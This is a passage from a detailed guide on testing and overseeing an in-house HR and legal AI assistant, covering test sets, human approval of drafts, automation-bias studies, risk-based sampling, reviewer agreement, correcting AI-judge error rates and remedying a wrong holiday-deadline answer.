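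The German lawyer should write the expected results before anyone sees the assistant's answers. If she writes them afterwards, she may accept a plausible draft as the standard. The assistant won't use the same words every time, so the test should check the figure, the deadline, the entry version and the routing rather than the exact text. The test should also run each question several times.

The company should set a separate pass mark for each version of the question. An assistant that missed every hidden complaint but handled all the other versions correctly would still pass 80% of the tests in the table.

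Five tests for each of the company's 350 texts would be 1,750 tests. Writing them would take about 290 hours at ten minutes each, so the company should start with the texts with the highest risk scores. It can then reuse the questions as regression tests, which take almost no effort to re-run.

A set like this can reveal weaknesses but can't measure the error rate, because awkward questions make up a much larger share of it than of the questions employees ask. To estimate that rate, the company needs to test the assistant on a random sample of real questions from the old HR inbox and keep the assistant unchanged during the test. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), from i.AI, a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services, suggests evaluating a "frozen snapshot" of a tool that is still changing.

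### Approval mode

Testing covers the questions someone thought of. In approval mode, a person also reads the ones nobody expected.

Wordsmith's drafts reach the legal team in the same Slack thread as the employee's question, so the reviewer can see what the employee wrote. Slack says Wordsmith can learn from an approved answer and apply it to similar questions later, so a mistake in a carelessly approved answer can spread, as a rushed edit can at Checkbox. Slack mentions customers who cut contract review time by 85%, but it gives no figure for errors that lawyers caught or missed.

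There is more evidence on Caddy, an assistant for the charity Citizens Advice, which gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and employment in England and Wales. Four local branches in Greater Manchester developed the tool with i.AI.

The charity's advisers use Caddy while helping clients. An adviser types a question into a workplace chat, and Caddy drafts a reply with links from GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor can edit the draft and then approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or down, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, as the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, explains. The adviser puts the answer into their own words for the client.

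Caddy's makers tested it in six local offices for four to six weeks. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers used it in over 1,000 calls and that a control group worked without it. The government's project page, *Caddy*, describes the test as a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts without revision, and the whole process took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority describes the result on resolving issues as the advisers' own assessment.

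The accounts differ on the time saved. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four and calls this a 50% drop, although it is 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News report, says the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four, but call length is a different measure from response time. None of these accounts gives the size of the two groups.

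Stanford Law School also treats the 80% approval rate as accuracy, writing that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten. But approval only shows that a supervisor accepted the draft. The share of correct drafts could be lower than 80% if supervisors approved some wrong ones, or higher if they rewrote some correct ones for style. The published accounts don't mention anyone rechecking the approved drafts without knowing the supervisor's decision, which would be needed to find out.

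Caddy's setting is also safer than an in-house first line. Two people handle each answer before the client hears it, and the adviser can ask the client for a missing fact. In the invented company's approval mode, only one person would review the draft before it reached the employee. That reviewer would work for the employer, the other party to the employee's contract, whereas Citizens Advice works for the client. Caddy also draws on public guidance, so it doesn't have to apply a private playbook with three countries' rules.

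### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, comes partly from the effort that corrections take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a draft also takes extra work in approval mode, where approving it takes one click and correcting it takes several minutes.

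In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In one with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The participants were ordinary people with little at stake, so a lawyer who has to sign off an answer would probably catch more errors.

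Experience seems to help, though not always by much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When an AI label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the members of the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Pathologists and other medical experts did much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They first judged for themselves whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, and then saw the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts were misled in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements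 more often, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

Other researchers have found little or no automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the three studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both the general public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Reviewers can therefore introduce errors into correct drafts. If the invented company's reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the 1,425 correct drafts each month, they would add about 14 errors.

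The experiment most like approval mode involves court review of requests for default judgments, which are rulings for the claimant because the defendant never responded. In Los Angeles, court staff check these requests in debt cases. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that shows the reviewer whether each legal requirement is met and quotes the relevant lines from the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students did half of the reviews with the assistant and half without.

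The students with the assistant judged the average requirement 5.3 percentage points more accurately and 26% faster. They didn't find every defect, however.

| Defect in the case | Cases with the defect | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date unproven, or claim too late | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address missing or unproven | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request exceeds the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
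| Amount of the debt missing or unproven | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Ownership of the debt missing or unproven | 6 | 50% | 50% |

The drop for the debtor's address is one case. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right.

The researchers' audit of the court is even more relevant to a company that plans to have staff approve drafts quickly. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, without AI. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had granted all 92. A case file runs to about 55 pages, far more than a playbook entry, so four minutes allows a more thorough check of an answer about holiday. But the audit shows that trained reviewers with too little time can miss serious errors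 even without AI influencing them.

Wrong answers that look ordinary, such as a German holiday deadline that is a year too early, are probably the hardest to catch because they contain nothing as easy to check as a case name. By 9 June 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented case law, according to Law Gazette (2026). Many of those errors got past someone who should have checked, even though anyone can look up an invented case.

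### What helps reviewers

Showing the source passage helps when it makes checking easier than working out the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) sums up five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only in that case. For the parental leave draft, the reviewer's screen could show the German entry next to the 7.5-day calculation. It should also show the employee's office, contract type and leave dates, so the reviewer can spot an answer taken from the wrong entry.

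Worledge and colleagues gave the source quotes to every student who had the assistant, so their experiment can't show how much the quotes contributed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that sources may also discourage checking, because people take a link as a sign of credibility and don't open it.

Specific checks are better than a general instruction to review carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because their generic checks couldn't reveal them. For the German draft, a useful check would be to ask whether she plans to work part-time during the leave, since the playbook lists that as a reason to refer the question.

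Asking reviewers to answer first makes them think before they see the draft. The reviewer of the parental leave question would enter a number of days and a deadline, and the software would then show the assistant's answer and highlight any difference. *AI Watchdog* reports that methods requiring this kind of commitment reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but it also cites a case where three such methods didn't reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial with doctors in which diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than one would expect.

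A checker who answers the question before reading the AI's draft uses up most of the time the draft was supposed to save, so this method is best kept for questions where a mistake would be serious. A draft may not save much time on simple questions anyway. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (dxw, 2026) concluded after a trial at England's Department for Education that AI agents won't save time on simple queries that staff can already answer correctly from memory.

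AI can mislead even a reviewer who has first done the work without it. About 100 law students at the University of Minnesota wrote legal memos without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise them with it. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired. A lawyer approving drafts at the end of a long day may well be both rushed and tired.

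Planting known errors shows whether the reviewers are paying attention. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose staff review the work of AI agents, and suggests measuring the share of planted flaws that nobody catches. The invented company could mix 40 wrong drafts a month into the approval queue, such as one that gives a German employee the English deadline or one that leaves out an exception. The software must hold these drafts back even if the reviewer approves them.

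If reviewers catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, though with so few drafts the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 83%. If 5% of the 1,500 real drafts are wrong, reviewers at that rate would stop about 52 of the 75 errors and let 23 through. The estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Obvious ones, such as a promise of 300 days of holiday, would inflate the detection rate.

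Planted errors also let an organisation tell reviewers at once whether they were right. Shaw and Nave gave half of 450 participants instant feedback and a bonus of 20 cents for each correct answer. The share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but they still accepted more than half of it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

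*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, provides weaker support. Students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often, but they may have found the fabrications because they were already more careful.

### Should a person approve every answer?

Suppose the invented company puts all 1,500 of its direct answers into approval mode. If reviewers pass 80% of the drafts in three minutes each and spend eight minutes on the rest, the average is four minutes:

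1,500 × 4 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a month

That is 75 drafts and five hours of reading every working day. At £90 an hour, the reading costs £9,000 a month, or £6 a draft. The share of drafts that need work could be higher than in Caddy's trial. The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that in two pilots with over 500 AI-drafted letters, just over 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed edits that took less than two or three minutes.

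The case for approving everything is stronger than the 100 hours suggest. Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and E its cost. Approval pays for itself when

p × d × E > cost of the review

If 5% of drafts contain an error and each error costs £1,500, reviewers only have to catch 8% of the errors to justify spending £6 a draft on review. A reviewer also reads the employee's message, which matters for the 70 questions a month that the assistant answers when it should have referred them. For example, most sorting rules would class the pregnant Californian employee's message as a simple vacation question, but a reviewer may realise that she also needs leave.

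Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice made a similar case for its supervisors' review. Asked whether it was an unnecessary step, he called it "a crucial safeguard" (SCVO, *Building Caddy*, 2025). Approving answers also helps lawyers show that they are supervising the assistant.

Opponents of universal approval argue that someone who approves 75 drafts a day, nearly all of them correct, will start to skim. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", which looks like human control but has little effect. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to change an answer. Approval also delays answers. Some Caddy advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves because they had to wait for supervisors, and in-house lawyers are less likely than those supervisors to be watching the queue.

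Reviewing some drafts also costs more than it saves. If one in 200 answers about notice periods is wrong and each error costs £200, a reviewer who caught every error would save an average of £1 per draft, but each review would cost £6.

Citizens Advice has been moving towards checking only some answers. In 2025 it planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. The government's *Building better frontline services* reports that Caddy now supports over 40 offices and sends answers for human checks "when needed", but doesn't explain who decides when a check is needed.

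The invented company can compare the two policies using its own numbers. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 drafts concern risky subjects, such as leave, bonus repayments and liability caps, and contain 45 of the 75 errors. Spending twelve minutes on each of the 300 would take 60 hours. If the extra time lets reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they would catch 36. Reviewers who spend four minutes on every draft would take 100 hours and need to catch 48% of all errors to match that. The company can test whether they do by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

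For a new assistant, it is better to have a lawyer approve every answer, because nobody yet knows which subjects are risky or how often the assistant misses a referral. The company can then drop the approval requirement one subject at a time. Approval alone is poor evidence that a subject is ready, since the reviewer may have been skimming, so a second lawyer should mark a sample without seeing the first decision. Questions about notice periods would produce the 149 error-free answers needed for a 2% error limit within a month, but holiday and parental leave, with 20 questions a month, would take more than seven months.

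## Which answers should be checked afterwards, and how many?

Once the invented company stops approving answers on a subject, no lawyer or HR specialist reads them unless it arranges a review. Specialists still see the 500 questions a month that the assistant refers to them, so they notice needless referrals. The 70 questions it should have referred are among the 1,500 it answers directly, so specialists don't see them without a review.

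### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Researchers testing whether an algorithm would decide better therefore have results only for the defendants whom judges chose to release, who aren't a random sample. D'Amour (2025) makes the more general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decisions that people hope to improve.

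The company's assistant chooses which questions to refer, so specialists give verdicts only on those questions. If the company uses these verdicts to adjust its triggers or its classifier, it will learn which referrals were unnecessary but not which questions the assistant should have referred and didn't. Every adjustment will therefore be towards fewer referrals.

The 2017 paper's remedy relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others, which shows what happens to people whom a stricter judge would have jailed. An assistant that applies one setting to everybody doesn't allow this comparison. But the company has an advantage over the courts, because a lawyer can read a direct answer in the log and decide whether the question should have gone to a person. Reading all 1,500 answers would take 250 hours a month at ten minutes each, so the company has to choose which ones to read.

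Reviews often cover only the referrals. Every year, Trading Standards, the consumer protection service of British local authorities, checks the quality of the cases it receives from a national advice line, according to Citizens Advice's *Trading Standards Review of CitA Consumer Service Cases* (2017). This can show whether the line passes on good information, but not how many callers it should have referred and didn't.

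### How many answers to read

Suppose a lawyer reads 60 of the 1,500 direct answers, picked at random, and finds no errors. If a share p of all the answers is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, that chance is 30%, so the lawyer's result is weak evidence against a 2% rate. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is just under 5%.

As with a single referral threshold, the upper bound on the error rate is the rate that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

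(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to the invented company.

| Answers read, none wrong | Error rate still possible | Wrong answers a month | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 150 | 5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 75 | 10 hours |
| 150 | 2% | 30 | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 15 | 50 hours |

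The rule works only when the sample contains no errors. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a lawyer who reads 60 will find three errors on average, and three errors in 60 are compatible with any error rate from about 1% to 14%. For the company, that means roughly 15 to 210 wrong answers a month, which is worrying but too wide a range to show whether last month was better.

The number of answers checked matters, not the percentage. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), criticised the Money and Pensions Service (MaPS), a public body that funds debt advice, for checking just under 1% of its debt advice cases. In the invented company, 1% would be 15 answers, and finding no errors in those 15 can't rule out an error rate of 18%. For a service with a million cases, 1% would be 10,000, far more than it needs to check.

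Some established schemes read even fewer. The Legal Aid Agency, which pays for legal aid in England and Wales, has independent solicitors review 12 files from each law firm. Its *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026) reports that government statisticians found at least 97.5% confidence that the resulting rating reflects the firm's overall quality. By the calculation above, a firm with 12 clean files could still have an error rate as high as 22%. The two claims are compatible because the agency wants a judgement on a five-point scale, and a firm that keeps poor records or gives careless advice will probably do so in several of the 12 files. Errors are harder to detect in such a small sample when a first-line assistant writes every answer fluently but gets one in 20 wrong.

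### Sampling by risk

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on notice periods and holiday balances. Suppose 50 of the 70 missed referrals are among the 300 risky answers from the approval example, and the other 20 are among the remaining 1,200 answers.

| Answers read | Missed referrals found, on average |
|---|---|
| 60 from all 1,500 | 2.8 |
| 60 from the 300 sensitive ones | 10 |
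| 60 from the sensitive ones and 60 from the rest | 11 |

In the same ten hours, sampling the sensitive group finds more than three times as many missed referrals. Ten examples are also much more useful than three because they may reveal a common cause, such as a trigger that doesn't detect treatment appointments. Correcting that cause can prevent many more missed referrals.

The company needs the extra ten hours of checking in the last row, even though they uncover only one more missed referral. Whoever drew up the list of sensitive subjects could include only what they had thought of. A question about whether the harassment policy covers the Christmas party may end up in the ordinary group under "events". If the lawyers never read that group, its 20 missed referrals stay hidden every month, and the list never improves.

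The company also can't calculate an overall figure without it. Ten missed referrals in 60 sensitive answers is 17%, and a manager who applies that rate to all 1,500 answers will report 250. The right estimate weights each group by its size:

300 × (10 / 60) + 1,200 × (1 / 60) = 50 + 20 = 70

The one missed referral found in the ordinary group represents 20, so the estimate is rough. The true number could be from about 40 to 160. If the company combines three months of similar results, the range narrows to about 50 to 110 a month.

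As well as certain subjects, the sensitive group should include answers from recently changed entries and questions that the classifier nearly referred. MaPS moved to risk-based sampling in May 2025. Its *CXQ Monthly Update June 2025* (2025) credited the changed sample sizes with supporting better quality, but a few weeks is too short to establish that.

How the company draws the sample matters as much as how large the sample is. The FCA also objected to MaPS because the organisations giving the advice chose which of their own cases to submit, which it considered open to improper use. The Legal Aid Agency avoids this with a randomisation tool. Firms can't choose or swap files, and reviewers work down the list from the top without being told why the agency picked the firm. In the invented company, software should draw the sample, and the person who runs the assistant shouldn't be able to change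 it.

The FCA also noted that MaPS took files only from the previous month, so it could miss harm that emerged later. The English employee who got the wrong holiday deadline loses nothing until 31 December 2027. A lawyer can spot that error in the month it happens by checking the answer against the law, but not if everyone believes the entry is right. The company should therefore reread a few older answers each month. To do so, it has to keep the text of those answers past its usual deletion date, if its privacy rules allow.

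### What the reviewer marks

A single mark of "good" or "bad" would not show whether an answer gave the wrong rule or missed a referral. Advice services already assess these separately. Under MaPS's *Quality Assurance Customer Facing Assessment Guidance* (2024), independent assessors mark whether a debt adviser asked for the relevant facts, gave accurate and current advice, took account of key dates, stayed within the organisation's authority, referred the client to other services where necessary, and kept a proper record. The Legal Aid Agency's criteria cover, in a similar order, the information the solicitor obtained, the advice given, and the steps taken afterwards.

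Five headings are enough for a first-line assistant. The table applies them to the pregnant Californian employee's question about her vacation. In this example, the assistant correctly told her that vacation days wouldn't build up during the leave, that she would keep those she had already earned, and that a cap applied.

| Heading | What the reviewer asks | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Is the rule right for this country on this date? | Met |
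| Facts | Did the assistant have every fact the answer depends on? | Met |
| Completeness | Does the answer include the deadlines, limits and exceptions? | Met |
| Source | Does the answer follow the right version of the right entry? | Met |
| Routing | Should a person have received this message? | Not met |

Her answer gets four marks out of five, or 80%. The Scottish Legal Aid Board's *Peer review* sets a pass mark of 75% for advice agencies. If her employer applied that threshold to single answers, this one would pass even though it left the company unaware of its five-day deadline. The Legal Aid Agency tells its reviewers not to average across files, because good work in some doesn't necessarily make up for poor work in others. A company should treat failed routing as a failed answer, whatever the other four marks are.

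The reviewer should first judge whether the question was routed correctly, using the employee's message and the HR record, before seeing the assistant's answer. Otherwise a fluent answer will make the question look routine, through the same automation bias that affects people who approve drafts.

The invented company's reviewers should also grade each failure for harm. MaPS uses three grades: no effect on the client, some effect but no loss, and actual financial loss or other harm. Its assessors look for evidence of harm in the case record. That would be too lenient here, because the log ends when the employee stops typing and will rarely record what she did next. The reviewers should instead grade the harm that could reasonably follow.

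The University of Strathclyde's *The Peer Review Process*, a guide to setting up peer review schemes, recommends no more than about 30 criteria and a scale of at most five points. The Law Society of Scotland's *C3* uses three marks (below, meets or exceeds requirements), measured against a reasonably competent solicitor of ordinary skills. An assistant shouldn't get credit for exceeding requirements, so it needs only the first two marks.

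Reviewers also have to apply the rules that were in force when the assistant answered. The Legal Aid Agency's *Updated peer review quality guides and criteria sheets* warns that reviewers may need two criteria sheets, depending on the dates of the files. For questions about German parental leave in January 2027, the reviewer needs versions 3 and 4 of the entry.

### Do two reviewers agree?

One lawyer's marks may depend on how strict that lawyer is. To check this, two lawyers should mark some of the same answers without seeing each other's marks. For example, both could read 50 sensitive answers and decide whether each question should have gone to a person.

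| | Lawyer B: refer | Lawyer B: answer directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: refer | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Lawyer A: answer directly | 3 | 38 | 41 |
| Total | 9 | 41 | 50 |

They agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%. But most questions don't need a person, so two lawyers who each picked nine at random would also agree often. Both would pick the same question 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2% of the time, and both would leave it out 0.82 × 0.82 = 67.2% of the time, which makes 70.5% in total. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of the score for the verdict predictions, divides their agreement beyond chance by the most they could have reached:

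κ = (0.88 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.59

People commonly describe a kappa of 0.59 as moderate agreement. The counts in the table are more useful in practice. At least one lawyer would have referred 12 questions, but both would have referred only six of them. The other six are worth discussing, because they may show that one lawyer overlooked something, or that the company has never decided whether an employee who mentions a back problem in passing should go to HR. In the second case, the playbook needs a rule, because the assistant can't follow one that the lawyers don't share. A high kappa doesn't prove that the marks are right, since both lawyers may miss the same hint.

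The choice of answers to mark twice also matters. The Scottish Legal Aid Board brings in a second reviewer when an agency scores between 50% and 75%. This protects agencies against a harsh reviewer, but poor work passed by a lenient reviewer doesn't get a second marking. A committee of specialists does, however, consider every report. The Legal Aid Agency sends 20% of its lowest passing ratings for a second review, and an independent expert compares the range of ratings that each reviewer gives. In the invented company, it would be enough at first to mark twice 20 of the 120 answers a month, chosen at random from both passes and failures. After a few months the company would have enough double-marked answers for a table like the one above.

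### Ratings, repeat questions and disputes

Companies already collect other signals at almost no cost. No published study appears to compare these signals with lawyers' grades of the same first-line answers, so the case for using each one depends on how it is produced.

Employee ratings are the weakest evidence of accuracy. An employee can judge whether an answer was quick, polite and clear, but she usually can't tell whether it was right, because she asked when she didn't know the rule. An employee in England who is wrongly told she has until the end of 2028 to take her holiday will probably give a better rating than one who is correctly told 2027. A high average rating, even 4.6 out of 5, is therefore little evidence that the answers are accurate. Negative ratings are still worth reading, because some employees do know that the answer contradicts their contract.

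Repeat questions are a slightly better signal. An employee who asks the same thing twice in a week, perhaps in different words, may not have understood the answer, may have left out a fact the first time, or may just have lost the message. The company can add repeat questions to the sensitive group and let a lawyer decide. People who believe a wrong answer don't ask again, so this signal misses the errors that do the most damage.

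Disputes provide the strongest evidence about a single answer, but they are rare and come late. Whenever an employee files a grievance or a customer contests a contract, someone should check whether the assistant answered a related question. The company can also run this check after ordinary events. If HR approves a medical leave in March, a search of that employee's earlier messages may show that she mentioned the treatment in January and nobody noticed. This finds missed referrals without sampling, but it involves reading a named employee's questions about her health. The company would need a legal basis for that, and in Germany probably the works council's agreement.

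Specialists can report the routing errors that reach them. The Citizens Advice consumer service gives bodies that receive its referrals a feedback form for reporting missing contact details or misdirected cases (Citizens Advice, 2021). In the invented company, two buttons on each referral, "not for me" and "no person needed", would count misdirected and needless referrals with little extra work.

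### Can another AI model mark the answers?

An AI judge, a language model told to mark another model's answers, could read all 1,500 in minutes. Whether the company can trust its marks depends on the model and on what it has to judge.

AI judges get the best results when they have a detailed checklist. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two groups of Korean lawyers and ten models marked answers to 44 legal problems. For each legal issue, they recorded whether the answer mentioned it and reached the right conclusion. Strong models from the Gemini and GPT families agreed significantly with the lawyers, but weaker open models agreed much less.

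Agreement was uneven on broader criteria. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Their scores correlated at 0.77 on whether the verdict was consistent with the real one, but at only 0.45 on the facts. On a simple categorical judgement, kappa was 0.45, which the paper calls substantial, though most people would call it moderate. The weak agreement on facts is a problem for first-line advice, where many errors come from missing or misread facts.

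Lawyers don't always agree with each other either. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), experts rated how satisfied the parties to a mediation were. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.34, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. Both figures were much higher for whether the parties had reached a consensus. A judge can therefore look poor because the question is vague, which is another reason for the five headings.

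AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on judicial exam tasks almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 where 1 is perfect. The paper takes this as a sign that they respond to real differences in quality. That may be true, but models trained on similar text can also share misconceptions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), an AI judge and legal professionals scored answers to the same 50 questions and agreed on the worst model but not on the best. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after comparing a judge's marks with those of the real examining committee for Poland's public procurement appeal body. The company also needs to know which of its own answers are wrong, which a ranking of models doesn't show.

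### Correcting the judge's count

Even a fairly good judge gives a misleading error rate. Suppose the invented company's judge passes 95% of right answers and fails 80% of wrong ones. With 1,425 right answers and 75 wrong ones, it will fail about 71 right answers and 60 wrong ones. That gives 131 apparent errors, or 8.7% of all answers, when the true error rate is 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct this with a sample that people have also marked. That sample provides r, the share of right answers the judge passes, and s, the share of wrong answers it fails. The corrected share of right answers is then

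(share the judge passed + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

In the example, this is (0.9125 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.95, which is correct.

The company has to estimate r and s from a human-checked sample. Because nearly all the answers are right, a small error in r, the share of right answers that the judge passes, has a large effect on the corrected error rate. If the company estimated r at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 7.5%. If it estimated 93%, the rate would be 2.4%. To estimate r to within two percentage points, lawyers would have to check about 450 right answers.

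They could then estimate the error rate from their own marks alone. Lee and colleagues compare this method with the judge-based estimate for the same amount of human work. With the invented company's figures, their formula implies that the judge-based estimate needs about twice as many human-checked answers to be equally precise. If 95% of answers are right, the judge gives an advantage only if it correctly marks more than about 96% of both the right answers and the wrong ones. Using a judge helps most when about half the answers are right, but a company shouldn't have released an assistant that inaccurate. The researchers tested seven recent judges on public votes comparing chatbots, and none was good enough to beat human marking alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, a much smaller model was good enough.

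The correction still works when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistake. So the company can reuse its estimates of r and s after a month with more wrong answers, but it shouldn't after changing the assistant's model, because the new model's style may lead the judge to accept more wrong answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one human-checked sample for two models is unreliable when the judge's accuracy differs between them, and that when the models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better. It recommends reporting r and s with their ranges alongside any corrected figure.

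An AI judge is much more useful for choosing which answers the lawyers read. If they read 60 of the 131 answers it failed, they would find about 27 errors, compared with three in a random 60. The judge still passes 15 wrong answers a month, so the lawyers also have to keep reading some answers chosen at random. The judge needs more than the playbook entry to check against, because if the entry is out of date, a judge that only compares answers with it will pass every wrong answer based on it.

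### What a monthly report should contain

If its lawyers read 60 sensitive and 60 ordinary answers each month, the invented company could replace its single containment figure with a short table. Suppose they found nine wrong answers in the sensitive sample and two in the ordinary one.

| Measure | This month | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 75% | The log |
| Wrong direct answers | About 85 (range 40 to 190) | Lawyers' sample |
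| Missed referrals | About 70 (range 40 to 160), or 16% of questions that needed a person | Lawyers' sample |
| Needless referrals | 120 of 500 | Specialists' marks |
| Misdirected referrals | 40 of 380 | Specialists' marks |
| Longest wait for a question with a legal deadline | Four working days | The referral queue |
| Reviewer agreement on routing | κ = 0.59 | Answers marked twice |

The lawyers estimate 85 wrong answers and can't know that the true number is 75. The report needs to include the range, because without it a fall from 85 to 65 next month would look like progress when it may well be chance. Below the table, the report should describe each error that could have made someone lose money or a right, since managers can act on a description more easily than on a percentage.

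A monthly sample of this size won't detect every change that matters. A rise from 70 to 90 missed referrals, as in the earlier change of setting, is well within the range. The company can test a new setting before adopting it by running last month's questions through it. A lawyer would then need about eight hours to read the 50 questions that the assistant would no longer refer.

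## How is a wrong answer put right once someone has relied on it?

When a reviewer finds a wrong answer, the company has to stop the assistant from giving it again and help the employees who already have it. According to The Markup, before New York City officials shut down their chatbot for businesses, they improved some answers, added disclaimers and apparently limited the questions it would take. The Markup mentions no attempt to find business owners who had followed the earlier answers. A company can identify who used its assistant because employees log in, whereas a city may be unable to identify the users of a public website.

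### One error from start to finish

This example uses the invented German rule change from the test set, the 12-month holiday deadline for parental leave starting in 2027 or later. The invented company should publish version 4 of its German entry, with the new deadline, on 1 January 2027. But the entry's owner is ill and has no deputy, so the assistant keeps using version 3 for everyone for another five weeks.

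On Friday 5 February, a lawyer working through the monthly sample reads an answer to an employee who is away from February through April. The assistant gave her until 31 December 2028, eight months after the correct date of 30 April 2028.

The lawyer suspends the German entry that afternoon. English and Californian employees still get direct answers, because their entries are correct. Deleting the German text from the document store would be risky. The search would then return the next closest passage, perhaps the entry on ordinary holiday, and models often answer from a passage that nearly fits. A suspended entry should instead stay in the store, with its answer text replaced by an instruction to refer every matching question.

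The company then has to find everyone who received the old deadline. It searches the log for direct answers given since 1 January that were based on version 3, and finds 11. The search uses the entry's number instead of the employee's words, so it also finds the person who typed "parentel leave from feb, are my days gone". Three of the 11 answers were right because they were about leave that began in 2026, and the other eight were wrong.

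Searching only five weeks is not enough, though, because people plan parental leave months ahead. Six more employees asked in the autumn about leave starting in 2027. The answers may have been correct at the time, but the employees will act on them after the rule has changed. A text search for the old deadline also finds two employees who got it from the entry on ordinary holiday, where it is repeated, and a manager who asked on behalf of two people in her team, which brings the total to 18 employees.

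Mallesons' *New regulatory guidance on consumer remediation*, a law firm's summary of guidance for Australian financial firms, describes a similar sequence. A firm secures its records, investigates the cause and extent of the failure, sets the period to review, identifies the people affected, and tests whether it has found them all. It also considers inviting other clients to come forward. In the invented company, the log won't include an employee who heard the old deadline from a colleague, so HR also posts a short correction for the whole German office.

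On Wednesday 10 February, HR writes to each of the 18. The employee in the lawyer's sample receives this message:

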